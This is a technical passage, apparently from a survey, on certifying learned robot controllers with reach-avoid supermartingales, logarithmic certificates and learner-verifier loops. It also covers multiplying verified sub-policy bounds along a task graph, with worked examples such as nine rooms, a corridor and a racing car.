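*Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves, under suitable assumptions, that barrier-like conditions with a discount factor are necessary for a reach-avoid bound that holds uniformly over a compact set of starting states. Under those assumptions, a function satisfying the conditions exists whenever such a bound holds, but a neural network of a chosen size may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it.

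### The multiplicative bound

In the corridor, V fell by a fifth of its value at every step, which is far more than 0.0125 when V is large. The proof of 1 − 1/λ ignores this. In 2023 Žikelić and colleagues replaced the decrease condition by a multiplicative one, for some γ between 0 and 1:

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ γ · V(x).

They also require V to be at least some δ > 0 outside the target. The two definitions describe the same functions, with different constants. A RASM with decrease ε satisfies the multiplicative condition with γ = 1 − ε/λ, because V − ε ≤ (1 − ε/λ)V whenever V ≤ λ. Conversely, a multiplicative RASM falls by at least (1 − γ)δ per step.

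The gain comes from time. Suppose that V can't reach λ in fewer than N steps. By then, the trend has had N steps in which to pull V down. To use this, divide the score M_t by γ^t while the run continues, and freeze the result when the run enters the target or V reaches λ. The expected value of M shrinks by a factor of at least γ per step and the division exactly makes up for that factor, so the rescaled score is still a supermartingale that starts at no more than 1. If V reaches λ at some time T ≥ N, the rescaled score is then at least λ/γ^T, which is at least λ/γ^N. Ville's inequality gives this a probability of at most γ^N/λ, so the sub-policy succeeds with probability at least

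1 − γ^N/λ.

The proof in the 2023 paper freezes the rescaled score one step before V reaches λ, so the score never reflects the failure. Freezing it at the step when V reaches λ fixes the proof, and the theorem is still true.

To find N, Žikelić and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L of V, which is the most that V can change per unit of distance, and the length Δ of the longest possible step. V rises by at most L·Δ in one step and has to rise by at least λ − 1, so they take

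N = floor((λ − 1)/(L·Δ)).

For λ = 10, γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, this gives N = 9/0.5 = 18. Since 0.99^18 is about 0.835, the bound is 1 − 0.0835, or about 0.917, compared with 0.9 from the simpler formula. The paper's table has 0.918 because it uses 2λ = 20 instead of N.

The formula for N can be pessimistic. In the corridor, V rises by 16 on the last step before the wall, so L = 16 and the formula gives N = 1 and a bound of 0.975. But the robot needs at least five steps to get from 5 to 10, and N = 5 gives a bound of 0.990. With base 3.9, the same five steps raise the bound only from 0.9989 to 0.9990. So the extra factor helps mostly when V is not already close to the best possible.

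Žikelić and colleagues argue that their result also tightens the bounds from stochastic barrier functions, but a barrier function corresponds to γ = 1, so γ^N = 1 and the bound does not improve. Without a target, γ can be below 1 only if the system settles where V is zero, which many safe systems never do. Earlier exponential barrier functions, which Santoyo and co-workers published in 2021, have a similar factor for a fixed time horizon, but their advantage disappears as the horizon grows. The bound 1 − γ^N/λ does not depend on a time horizon.

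### Does the gain grow exponentially with λ?

Žikelić and colleagues describe their bound as exponentially tighter in λ because N grows with λ in the formula. In their table, γ stays at 0.99 and L at 5 while λ rises from 10 to 1,000. They conclude that a 99.9% guarantee needs a λ of about 100 instead of 1,000.

But L can't stay fixed. V has to climb from at most 1 in the entry set to at least λ in the unsafe set. If d is the shortest distance between these sets, then L is at least (λ − 1)/d. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, state this inequality as a reason why high probabilities are hard to verify. Substituting it into the formula for N gives a consequence that neither paper draws:

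N ≤ (λ − 1)/(L·Δ) ≤ d/Δ.

N can't exceed the number of maximum-length steps that fit between the entry set and the unsafe set, however large λ is. For a given γ, the gain is exponential in that number.

In the 3-by-3 building, for example, the entry set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in both coordinates. The theorem measures distance by adding the differences in the two coordinates, so the farthest point, the top-right corner, is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 from the entry set. With L = 5, V therefore can't exceed 1 + 5 × 4.8 = 25 anywhere in the building. This rules out λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, which would need L to be at least 20.6 and 208 respectively.

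Even if the only unsafe point were in that far corner, N could be at most 4.8/0.1 = 48. Since 0.99^48 is about 0.617, the factor could cut the bound on the failure probability by at most 38%. The last column of the table below shows the resulting ceiling for γ = 0.99.

| λ | 1 − 1/λ | Bound in the 2023 paper | Highest bound the arena allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.91820 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99866 | 0.9938 |
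| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.99938 |

The published values for 100 and 1,000 exceed the ceiling. With γ = 0.99, a 99.9% guarantee would need λ of at least about 617. Real walls are also much closer than the far corner. For a wall on the edge of the first room, 0.4 from the entry set, N is at most 4, and λ = 10 gives a bound of only 0.904.

The algorithm also limits how small γ can be, because it computes γ = 1 − δ/λ, where δ is the smallest expected decrease that the check has established. V is at most 1 in the entry set and can't fall below 0, so δ can't exceed 1 unless the robot starts in the target. For λ = 1,000, the computed γ is therefore at least 0.999 and can't be as low as 0.99. The multiplicative bound is still never worse than 1 − 1/λ, and it requires no extra computation. The improvement is largest when the robot moves in small steps far from danger.

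### Training the policy and its certificate together

People can sometimes write down V by hand, as in the corridor. For systems with polynomial equations, engineers have also used convex optimisation to search for polynomial certificates, although this scales badly with the number of state variables. A neural network can represent many more functions, but a trained network is only a candidate certificate. The *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that, because of approximation errors, learned certificates carry no guarantee until someone verifies them.

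In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues combined training and verification in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The method can train a policy from scratch, adjust an existing one, or keep the policy fixed and train only V. The 2023 work uses the same loop.

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can supply the starting policy π.
2. The learner adjusts the networks for π and V to minimise a loss. This has one term for each of the entry, safety and decrease conditions, and each term is positive where sampled states violate the condition. A further term penalises large Lipschitz constants. The output layer of V can't produce negative numbers, so nonnegativity needs no training.
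3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check succeeds, the algorithm returns π, V and the bound. Otherwise, the verifier adds the states where the check failed to the learner's training set, and the loop returns to step 2.

The verifier can't visit infinitely many states, so it lays a grid over the state space and checks a stricter condition at each grid point. Suppose that every state x is within distance τ of some grid point z. Moving from z to x changes V by at most τ·L_V, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. It also changes the policy's action by at most τ·L_π, and the state after the next step by at most τ·L_f·(1 + L_π), where L_π and L_f are the constants of the policy and the dynamics. The expected next value of V therefore changes by at most τ·L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π). Adding the two changes in V gives τ·K, with

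K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected value of V falls by more than τ·K at z, it falls at x as well.

The expectation of V over the noise is also difficult to compute, so Badings and colleagues bound it from above. They divide the possible disturbances into cells, bound the largest value of V after a disturbance in each cell, and sum these bounds weighted by the cells' probabilities. To check the entry and safety conditions, the verifier uses interval arithmetic, which takes a whole cell of states and computes a range that contains every possible output of the network.

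The initial value of λ is 1/(1 − p), where p is the required probability. If training fails, the 2023 version gradually lowers λ and tries again, as long as 1 − γ^N/λ still exceeds p. A lower λ makes the safety condition easier to satisfy.

### What limits the loop

As with any proof against a known model, the bound holds for the real robot only as far as the model matches the robot. The user also has to supply L_f and, for the multiplicative bound, Δ.

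The number of state variables limits the method even with a perfect model. Suppose L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, so that K = 20. With τ = 0.001, the expected value of V must fall by more than 0.02 at every grid point that the check covers. A uniform grid for this τ has 9 million points in the nine-room square, about 91 billion in a cube with the same side length, and about 1.3 quadrillion in four dimensions.

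High probabilities make this worse through the inequality for L. With a wall 0.4 from the entry set, a 99.9999% guarantee requires L_V to be at least 2.5 million. For the same dynamics and policy, K is then at least 10 million. Since V is at most 1 in the entry set, it can't fall by more than 1 there, so τ must be below one ten-millionth. Even in two dimensions, a uniform grid this fine would need about 900 trillion points.

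The loop also does not always end, and it never produced a certificate for some of the nine-room subtasks. A timeout can mean that the policy is poor, the network for V is too small, or the grid is too coarse, and the algorithm does not determine which.

### Logarithmic certificates

The steep climb of V comes from the scale on which it measures risk. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of a RASM, which they call a logRASM. Its conditions are:

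- V(x) ≤ 0 in the entry set.
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) on unsafe states.
- At every state x outside the target with V below that level, log E[exp V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε.

The exponential of a logRASM is a RASM, so the success bound p follows as before. To prove a success probability of 99.9999%, the logRASM has to rise by only 13.8 between the entry set and the unsafe set, whereas a RASM has to rise by 999,999. With the wall 0.4 away, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant falls from 2.5 million to about 35. Exponentiating the logRASM's decrease condition gives a multiplicative decrease with γ = e^(−ε). Badings and colleagues say their techniques would work for multiplicative RASMs, but they did not test this.

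Taking logarithms makes the decrease condition stricter for the same function, because log E[exp V] is at least as large as E[V]. In practice, the benefit of the lower scale outweighs this. Taking logarithms also allows a coarser grid. Moving a distance τ changes V after the next step by at most τ·K, where K is now L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1). This multiplies the expectation of exp V by at most e^(τK), which adds at most τ·K to its logarithm, so a margin of τ·K is enough. In an example with p = 0.9999, this check works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension than a direct check of exp V would need, which reduces the number of points by a factor of over 3,600 in two dimensions.

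#### Tighter Lipschitz constants

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable, so the verifier uses an upper bound, and a looser bound requires a finer grid. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. It is usually loose, because the changes that one layer magnifies most are rarely the ones that the next layer magnifies most.

Badings and colleagues instead weight each neuron by its effect on later layers. They also use the fact that common activation functions are averages of the identity and another simple function. For a network with two hidden neurons, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 10, either refinement alone gives 6, and both together give 4, which is the exact value. On the networks from the experiments, their method took 0.2 seconds. The competing solver LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to return its first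 constant, which was 40% larger on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one than theirs.

Their verifier also refines the grid only where a finer one could help. If a grid point fails the stricter check but satisfies the original condition, the verifier splits its cell into smaller ones, by a factor that depends on how badly the check failed. If a point violates the original condition, refinement can't fix the problem, so the verifier returns the failures to the learner.

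#### Results

Badings and colleagues compared the full method with their own implementation of the 2022 approach on four tasks with two state variables. They ran each task with ten random seeds and a 30-minute limit, and counted a setting as failed if three or more seeds ran out of time. The times exclude the initial training of the policy.

| Task | 2022 approach: highest bound and mean time | Full method: mean time for 99.9999% |
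|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9%, 699 s | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80%, 721 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80%, 252 s | 137 s |

The full method's running time hardly depends on the required probability. On the linear system, it took 47 seconds for 80% and 42 seconds for 99.9999%. The two improvements, logarithms and tighter Lipschitz constants, also work better together. On the harder layout, the method proved success probabilities of up to 99% with logarithms alone, and none with tighter Lipschitz constants alone.

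With three state variables, the method verified a triple integrator to 99.9999% in about 450 seconds and a planar robot to 99.99% in about 400, but it failed on the robot at 99.9999%. The 2022 approach failed on both tasks at 90% and above. With four variables, the method reached 99.99% within 90 minutes for only five of ten seeds. Using logarithms removes most of the extra computation needed to prove a high probability, but each added dimension still increases the computation.

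Badings and colleagues also started the loop from policies trained with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms for between 10,000 and a million steps. Most of these runs succeeded, but no single pair of learner settings was reliable on every task, and longer initial training tended to make verification slightly slower. Because the learner keeps changing the policy while it searches for a certificate, the proof covers the adjusted policy. Anyone who has measured where the original sub-policy usually finishes has to repeat the measurement on the adjusted one.

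### Higher dimensions and continuous time

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) study systems that move continuously under random forces, modeled by stochastic differential equations. These systems have no discrete next step over which to take an expectation, so they use the generator, which gives the expected rate of change of V at a state and depends on V's first and second derivatives. If V is nonnegative, at most 1 in the entry set and at least β on unsafe states, and its expected rate of change is negative elsewhere outside the target, the success probability is at least 1 − 1/β. They adapt this theorem from Neustroev and co-workers, who used it in 2025 to verify fixed controllers with two state variables. A network for V must have second derivatives, which rules out the common ReLU activation.

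Their main method divides the state space into cells and computes guaranteed bounds on V and its rate of change over each cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations of the certificate's conditions, so a loss of zero is itself a proof and the method doesn't need a separate verifier. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells to limit their number. It can train the controller at the same time, using the certificate's conditions to steer it towards behaviour that is easier to prove. The method works for systems with up to about five state variables.

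For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with randomly sampled states. They train only the last layer of the network for V, which turns the problem into a linear program and makes very large samples practical. The method scaled to at least ten state variables. However, it guarantees only that, with high confidence, the conditions on V hold outside a set that has small probability under the sampling distribution. Nothing is known about V inside that set, so this guarantee does not by itself bound the success probability. For example, a doorway may occupy a thousandth of a building, but every run may have to pass through it. If the conditions fail there, the proof of the 1 − 1/β bound is invalid.

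### Reusing a certificate after a change

*VeRecycle* (2025) also saves time, by reusing an old proof when the system changes. This is possible because the decrease condition on V at a state depends only on the dynamics at that state. Suppose someone polishes part of a floor, and the robot now slips there in a way nobody has modelled. Let c be the lowest value of V on the polished part. Wherever V is below c, the dynamics are the same as before, so V still falls in expectation. If c is greater than 1, V is therefore a valid RASM for the new floor, with λ replaced by the smaller of λ and c.

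For example, if λ was 10 and V is at least 4 on the polished part, the guarantee falls from 90% to 75%, but it requires no new training or checking. Every run in which V reaches 4 now counts as a failure, even though most such runs might recover. If the polished part includes places on the robot's usual route where V is low, c may be 1 or less, and then the old certificate gives no guarantee until someone models the new floor and checks the decrease condition there.

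## When the bounds for separate sub-policies can be multiplied

A certificate covers only one sub-policy, but for the whole task we need a bound on the sequence. Under five premises, we can get one by multiplying the separate bounds, so two sub-policies with bounds of 0.9 give 0.81. If one of the premises fails, the true probability of success can be zero, however high the product is.

### The composition theorem

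Consider a chain of k subtasks. Subtask i has an entry set, an exit set, an unsafe set and a sub-policy πᵢ. The controller runs π₁ until the state enters the exit set of subtask 1, then runs π₂, and so on. Subtask i succeeds if the run reaches its exit set without first entering its unsafe set. The theorem has these premises:

- Handover: each exit set lies inside the entry set of the next subtask.
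- Uniformity: πᵢ succeeds with probability at least pᵢ from every state in its entry set.
- Complete state: the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.
- Safety: the unsafe set of each subtask contains every state that the task forbids on that edge.
- Switching: the controller changes sub-policy when the run first enters the exit set, and at no other time.

The chain then completes the task with probability at least p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k from any starting state in the entry set of subtask 1.

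The proof looks at the run at each switch. Write Sᵢ for the event that subtasks 1 to i all succeed.

1. Suppose that Sᵢ has happened, and let x be the state at the switch. Since x is in the exit set of subtask i, it is also in the entry set of subtask i+1.
2. Because the state is complete, the rest of the run has the same probabilities as a fresh run of πᵢ₊₁ from x. Let g(x) be the success probability of that fresh run. By uniformity, g(x) is at least pᵢ₊₁.
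3. The state x differs from run to run, so we average over all runs in which Sᵢ happened: P(Sᵢ₊₁) = P(Sᵢ) · E[g(x) | Sᵢ]. An average of numbers that are all at least pᵢ₊₁ is itself at least pᵢ₊₁, so P(Sᵢ₊₁) ≥ P(Sᵢ) · pᵢ₊₁.
4. Starting from P(S₀) = 1 and repeating step 3 for each subtask gives the product.

Step 2 restarts the process at a random time, which the strong Markov property permits. In discrete time, this follows from the ordinary Markov property, provided that the history up to the switch determines when the switch happens. For example, the controller can switch when the robot first enters the doorway, but not when it leaves the doorway for the last time, because recognising the last exit requires knowing the future. If a sub-policy has internal memory, either the state must include that memory or the controller must reset it at each switch.

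The product is the best lower bound obtainable from the pᵢ alone, because if every πᵢ succeeds with probability exactly pᵢ from each of its entry states, the chain's success probability equals the product.

RASMs fit the theorem well because their bounds hold from every state in the entry set. In CLAPS, Žikelić and colleagues also satisfy the handover premise by construction, because each vertex of the graph has one region, which is the exit set for incoming edges and the entry set for outgoing edges. In the nine rooms, these regions are squares of side 0.2 at the room centres. The three edges on the route they found have verified bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to give an end-to-end bound of 33%.

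### Dependent subtasks

The bounds can be multiplied even if the subtasks' successes are not independent. The proof requires only a lower bound on the probability that the next subtask succeeds from wherever the last one ended.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor on the left or the right with equal probability and stays on that side. The corridor has two stretches, and passing each one is a subtask. On the left, the robot passes the near stretch with probability 0.8 and always passes the far one. On the right, it always passes the near stretch and passes the far one with probability 0.8. The outcomes are dependent, since a robot that has passed the near stretch is more likely to be on the right, where the far stretch is harder. The probability of passing both is 0.8 on either side. Each subtask has a lower bound of 0.8 that holds from every entry state, and the product of these bounds, 0.64,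 is a valid lower bound on the probability of passing both.

Averaged over the two sides, each subtask succeeds with probability 0.9, but the product 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is higher than the true probability that both succeed. Unlike multiplying worst cases, multiplying averages requires an assumption about how the subtasks depend on each other.

### Why an average over entry states is not enough

The error in the corridor was only one percentage point, but it can be as large as the bound itself. The earlier controller that fails only from one corner of its starting square has an average success probability of 0.95. Suppose it runs second in a chain, after a sub-policy that always succeeds and always stops in that corner, perhaps because the corner is nearest to the door. The product of the two success probabilities is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, but the chain always fails.

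Only uniformity fails in this example. The handover premise holds because every exit state lies inside the next entry set. The true worst-case bound for the second sub-policy is 0, and the theorem gives the correct answer with that value. To get a useful bound, an engineer can remove the corner from the entry set and retrain the preceding sub-policy to stop elsewhere, or train the second sub-policy to handle the corner.

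Step 3 of the proof also shows that an average of g(x) is good enough if it is taken over the states in which successful runs of the earlier subtasks end. If we know this average exactly for each subtask, the product is the exact success probability of the chain. DiRL's theorem uses success probabilities of this kind. But each average is specific to one sequence of predecessors. If someone retrains an earlier sub-policy, or sends the robot into the room through another door, the average changes and the old figure no longer applies, unless a correction accounts for the shift in entry states. A uniform bound still holds after any change of predecessor that satisfies the handover premise.

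When the handover premise fails, the bounds cannot be multiplied, because a certificate gives no bound for a run that starts even slightly outside the entry set. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) therefore includes a similar inclusion condition in its definition of composable subsystems.

### Batteries, draughts and deadlines

Suppose that each of two subtasks uses 60% of a full battery, and that an engineer has shown that each succeeds with probability at least 0.95 when it starts with a full battery. Multiplying these bounds gives about 0.90. But when the robot does one subtask after the other, it starts the second with 40% charge and always runs out before finishing.

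If the state includes only the robot's position, the problem does not appear in the proof, because the exit square of one subtask lies inside the entry square of the next and each bound holds from every position. If the state also includes the battery charge, the proof fails at the handover, because the second entry set contains only states with a full battery and no run of the first subtask ends in one. The engineer can then certify the second sub-policy from lower charges or add a subtask for recharging. However, the extra state dimension means that checking the certificate takes much more computation.

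A hidden variable can make the product of the bounds wrong even when no subtask changes it. Suppose a steady draught blows east for the whole run with probability 0.5 and west otherwise. One subtask succeeds only if the draught blows east, and the next only if it blows west. Each succeeds with probability 0.5 from every position in its entry set, so the product is 0.25, but no run can complete both. The model given at the start excludes such a draught because it draws the disturbance ω(t) anew at each step. However, a real robot may well have constant hidden variables, such as the wear on a wheel or a sensor's calibration error, which link the subtasks in a way that the proof does not cover. If their possible values are known, the engineer can add them to the state, and each bound then has to hold for the least favourable value.

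If the whole task has a deadline, its subtasks also share the available time. Bounds without a time limit are then not enough, since every subtask may succeed and the whole task still finish late. One solution is to give each subtask its own deadline, with these adding up to no more than the total, and to bound the probability that each subtask succeeds on time. A RASM provides such a bound. The expected number of steps before the run stops is at most 1/ε, so by Markov's inequality the run lasts more than t steps with probability at most 1/(εt). The sub-policy therefore succeeds within t steps with probability at least 1 − 1/λ − 1/(εt). In the corridor with V(x) = 2^(x−5), where λ is 32 and ε is 0.0125, this lower bound is 0.869 for a deadline of 800 steps.

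### Safety conditions and the moment of switching

A chain of successful subtasks satisfies the specification only if each subtask avoids everything that its edge forbids. A smaller unsafe set makes a certificate easier to find, but it may leave out some of what the edge forbids. Žikelić and colleagues describe the unsafe region for each edge in the nine rooms as the walls next to the rooms that the edge passes through. If this description is taken literally, a run could go through an open door into a third room, touch a wall on its far side and return, without this counting as a failure under the edge's certificate. If the task is to touch no wall anywhere, the engineer has to include all walls in the unsafe set, or treat the open side doors as unsafe too.

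The switch itself has no similar gap. A RASM is at most 1 on the entry set and at least λ > 1 on the unsafe set, so the two sets can't overlap. A state that satisfies the handover premise is therefore safe for the next subtask.

The switching premise is easy to satisfy in a simulator, where the program knows the exact state. A real robot has to infer from its sensors whether it has arrived. If it switches too early, the next sub-policy starts outside its entry set. If it switches too late, the old sub-policy keeps running inside or beyond the exit set, where the expected-decrease condition may not hold. It may then steer the robot somewhere unsuitable.

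We can allow for occasional detector errors. Suppose that, from every entry state of subtask i, the detector makes a mistake during the subtask with probability at most eᵢ. Then the sub-policy succeeds and the switch happens correctly with probability at least pᵢ − eᵢ, which can replace pᵢ in the product. But we also have to establish eᵢ for every entry state, because a detector that is right 99% of the time on a test set may always be wrong in one doorway.

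### The product and the union bound

There is a cruder way to combine the bounds. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities and gives 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ).

| Chain | Product | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Three edges at 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Five edges at 0.75 | 0.24 | below 0, so no information |
| Ten edges at 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.90 |
| The verified nine-room route | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A run can fail in only one subtask, because after failing it never reaches the later ones. The chain's failure probability is therefore exactly r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k, where rᵢ is the probability that the run reaches subtask i and fails there. The union bound replaces each rᵢ by 1 − pᵢ, as if every run reached every subtask, whereas the product accounts for runs that have already failed. For two subtasks, the resulting bounds on success differ by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is negligible when p₁ and p₂ are close to 1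 and large when they are near 0.75, as they are for many of the certificates in the nine rooms.

Under the theorem's premises, the product is never worse than the union bound, so there is no reason to use the union bound. But the union bound remains valid under any kind of dependence, as long as 1 − pᵢ is an upper bound on rᵢ. In the draught example, half of all runs fail in the first subtask and the other half in the second. The union bound gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct, while the product, 0.25, is too high. The union bound does not help in the bad-corner example, because the average there suggested a failure probability of 0.05 for a subtask in which every run of the chain fails, and no way of combining the numbers can correct that error.

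### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have long divided proofs about large systems in a similar way. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they verify each component separately under an assumption about the rest of the system. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also satisfies guarantee G. Under the simplest rule, if M₁ satisfies A in any environment and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩ holds, then the combination of M₁ and M₂ satisfies G.

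For each sub-policy in a chain, the assumption is that the run starts in the entry set, and the guarantee is that it safely reaches the exit set with probability at least pᵢ. The handover premise turns the guarantee of one subtask into the assumption of the next. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes assume-guarantee rules for systems that combine neural networks with conventional parts, and identifies choosing suitable assumptions as the main difficulty. Choosing entry sets is likewise the main difficulty here. The bound pᵢ must hold from the worst state in the entry set, so it may be low if the set is large, but the preceding sub-policy may rarely reach a small set. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies the same idea within a single large network, splitting its verification into sub-problems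 because checking the whole network takes too much memory.

*Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) develops a probabilistic form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Its components are probabilistic automata, close relatives of MDPs. An adversary is a rule that settles every choice the model leaves open. The query ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that the guarantee G holds under every adversary of M for which the assumption A holds. Both A and G can contain probabilities.

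One of their examples has a sensor and a device. When the sensor detects a fault, it should send the device a warning and then a shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it leaves out the warning. With a warning, the device always powers down correctly. Without one, it does so with probability 0.9. The system therefore fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. We can get the same answer without building a model of the whole system. The sensor alone satisfies the assumption "a warning comes before the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8". Under every adversary that satisfies this assumption, the device alone powers down correctly with probability at least 0.98. The failure probabilities multiply in this example because the system fails only if both parts go wrong. In a chain, which fails as soon as one part goes wrong, the success probabilities multiply instead.

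The sensor and the device run in parallel and exchange signals, which makes the theory harder than it is for a chain. In a chain, only one sub-policy runs at a time and only the state passes to the next, so a short proof is enough. Comparing probabilistic components by the probabilities of the action sequences they can produce is unreliable for larger systems, because the comparison can hold between two components and fail once each of them runs alongside a third. Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid this comparison and use linear programming to check whether any adversary can meet several probability requirements at once. They verified some systems that were too large to analyse as a whole. More recent work on probabilistic automata includes *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026).

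### Chains without noise: a racing car

In a model without noise, a sub-policy either succeeds or fails from a given state. If every sub-policy succeeds from all its entry states, each p is 1, and so is the product, however long the chain. If each bound is instead 0.99, the product for 100 subtasks is about 0.37. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, proved a composition theorem for the noise-free case and applied it to a simulation of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car.

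The car has to drive round a track without touching the walls. The track consists of segments 1.5 metres wide, of five types: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car doesn't know in advance which segment comes next, so the proof has to cover every possible sequence. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car never crashes and completes one segment after another forever if three things hold:

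- Every starting state lies in the entry region of some segment.
- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car safely reaches the exit region, and it does not leave the segment anywhere else.
- From every exit state, the car arrives in the entry region of the next segment, whichever type that is.

One network was trained for the 90-degree right turn and another for the 120-degree right turn, in about 15 minutes each. Mirrored versions handle the left turns, and the 90-degree network also drives the straights. For comparison, single networks with up to 256 neurons in each of two layers were trained on one complete track. None finished a lap safely, although a larger network or a different reward might have done better.

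#### Finding the regions and recognising the segments

An algorithm proposes the entry and exit regions, which are boxes in the space of positions, headings and speeds. It simulates runs from the current entry boxes and enlarges the exit box whenever a run ends outside it. The entry boxes must then grow to contain every state in which the car can arrive, while still excluding states that lead to a crash. The algorithm returns the smallest boxes consistent with all the simulated runs, or reports that none exist. The entry box it found was 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with headings within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and a single speed of 2.4 metres per second. The simulated runs only suggest the boxes, so for the proof the researchers used Verisig, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the car can reach.

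The car has a laser scanner, and the model reduces its 1,081 rays to 21. The scanner has a range of 5 metres, so the start of a sharp turn can look just like a straight. Six further networks estimate which type of segment the car is in and when the car has left that segment. In simulation, they sometimes chose the wrong type while the car was far from a turn, then switched to the right one later. Ivanov and colleagues verify each segment with the complete controller, including any stretch where it runs the wrong sub-policy, so they do not have to assume that the estimates are right. This removes the switching premise, but the proofs are no longer separate for each sub-policy, and retraining one network can invalidate the proof for every segment.

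#### The cost of the proof

The controller acts ten times per second, and the car travels 24 centimetres between actions, so the controller may notice a new segment up to 24 centimetres late. To cover this delay, the researchers lengthened the entry region by about 25 centimetres. They then cut the region into small pieces and verified each piece separately, because the computed sets grow too large if they start from the whole region.

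| Turn | With delayed switching: 1,000 pieces, average time per piece | Without delay: 20 pieces, average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 5.80 hours | 2.18 hours |
| 90 degrees left | 7.08 hours | 2.38 hours |
| 120 degrees right | 12.22 hours | 2.97 hours |
| 120 degrees left | 11.41 hours | 2.87 hours |

The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total with the delay and about 200 hours without it. On the 80-core machine used, the larger total corresponds to about 19 days if each piece occupied one core. A tenth of a second of uncertainty about the switch therefore multiplied the computation time by more than 170. Perception also added computation. When the controller received the exact state instead of the laser scan, each turn needed only 24 pieces, and each piece took under five minutes.

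Straight segments can have any length above a minimum, so Ivanov and colleagues used induction. They showed that the car keeps returning to a small set of headings and distances from the wall, moves forward each time, and stays within safe limits in between. The proof took only 21 checks.

The result covers infinitely many tracks with a finite number of proofs. It took three or four attempts with different reward functions before a controller passed. The theorem also assumes that the motor and laser scanner have no noise. With noise, the car would sometimes miss an entry box 8 centimetres wide, and the guarantee would no longer hold with certainty.

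### Certainty or probability

Other researchers have also composed proofs for learned controllers. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) uses a sequence of certificates to show that a simulated spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) takes a system with linear dynamics and a set of trained networks, and looks for an order in which to run the networks so that the system always satisfies an LTL task from every starting state in a given set.

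The 2022 paper calls compositional methods impractical for safety-critical applications when they guarantee only a lower bound on a probability, and adds that such guarantees typically hold for a single starting state. The point about starting states does not apply to RASMs. The objection to probabilities is fair for a bound like 33%, which no operator would accept for a machine that works near people. But if the noise follows a normal distribution, a large enough disturbance can push the robot into a wall whatever the controller does, so every controller has some probability of failure. With bounded noise, a proof that the controller always succeeds is possible in principle, but the controller must then withstand every possible sequence of disturbances, including ones that would almost never occur.

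## Choosing a route through the graph and dividing the required probability

Once each edge of a task graph has a bound, the bound for a route is the product of the bounds along it. A planner has to find a route with a high product, preferably without training sub-policies that no good route needs. CLAPS proves the highest bound it can on each edge and then compares routes. Neary and co-workers instead start with the probability required for the whole task, divide it into a requirement for each sub-policy, and change the division when training falls short.

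### How CLAPS searches the graph

CLAPS, a procedure by Žikelić and colleagues, takes as input the system's equation, the noise distribution, the starting region, a SPECTRL formula and a required probability p.

1. Translate the formula into an abstract graph with a source s and a target t. List the vertices so that every edge leads from an earlier vertex to a later one, which is always possible in an acyclic graph.
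2. Set Prob[s] = 1. For every vertex v, Prob[v] will hold the best proven lower bound on the probability of reaching v safely.
3. Go to the next vertex v in the list, set Prob[v] = 0, and find the predecessors u of v with Prob[u] ≥ p.
4. For each such u, search for the highest probability p(u, v) at which the learner and verifier can produce a sub-policy with a RASM. If Prob[u] · p(u, v) is greater than Prob[v], store it as the new Prob[v].
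5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to and including t. If Prob[t] ≥ p, trace the best predecessors back from t to s and return the sub-policies on that path. Otherwise, report failure.

Step 4 uses binary search. CLAPS might first try to certify a probability of 0.5, then 0.75 if it succeeds or 0.25 if it fails, and so on until it reaches the precision the user set. Each attempt involves full training and verification, and finding the limit to within 0.01 takes about seven attempts per edge. The limit is the highest probability that this procedure could prove in the time allowed, so a longer run or a different network might give a higher one for the same edge.

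CLAPS can keep only the best product at each vertex without missing a better path, because a RASM bound holds from every state in the entry set, so an edge out of u has the same bound however the robot reached u. Unlike DiRL, whose edge weights depend on the route taken so far, CLAPS finds the path with the highest product, given the bounds it has proved.

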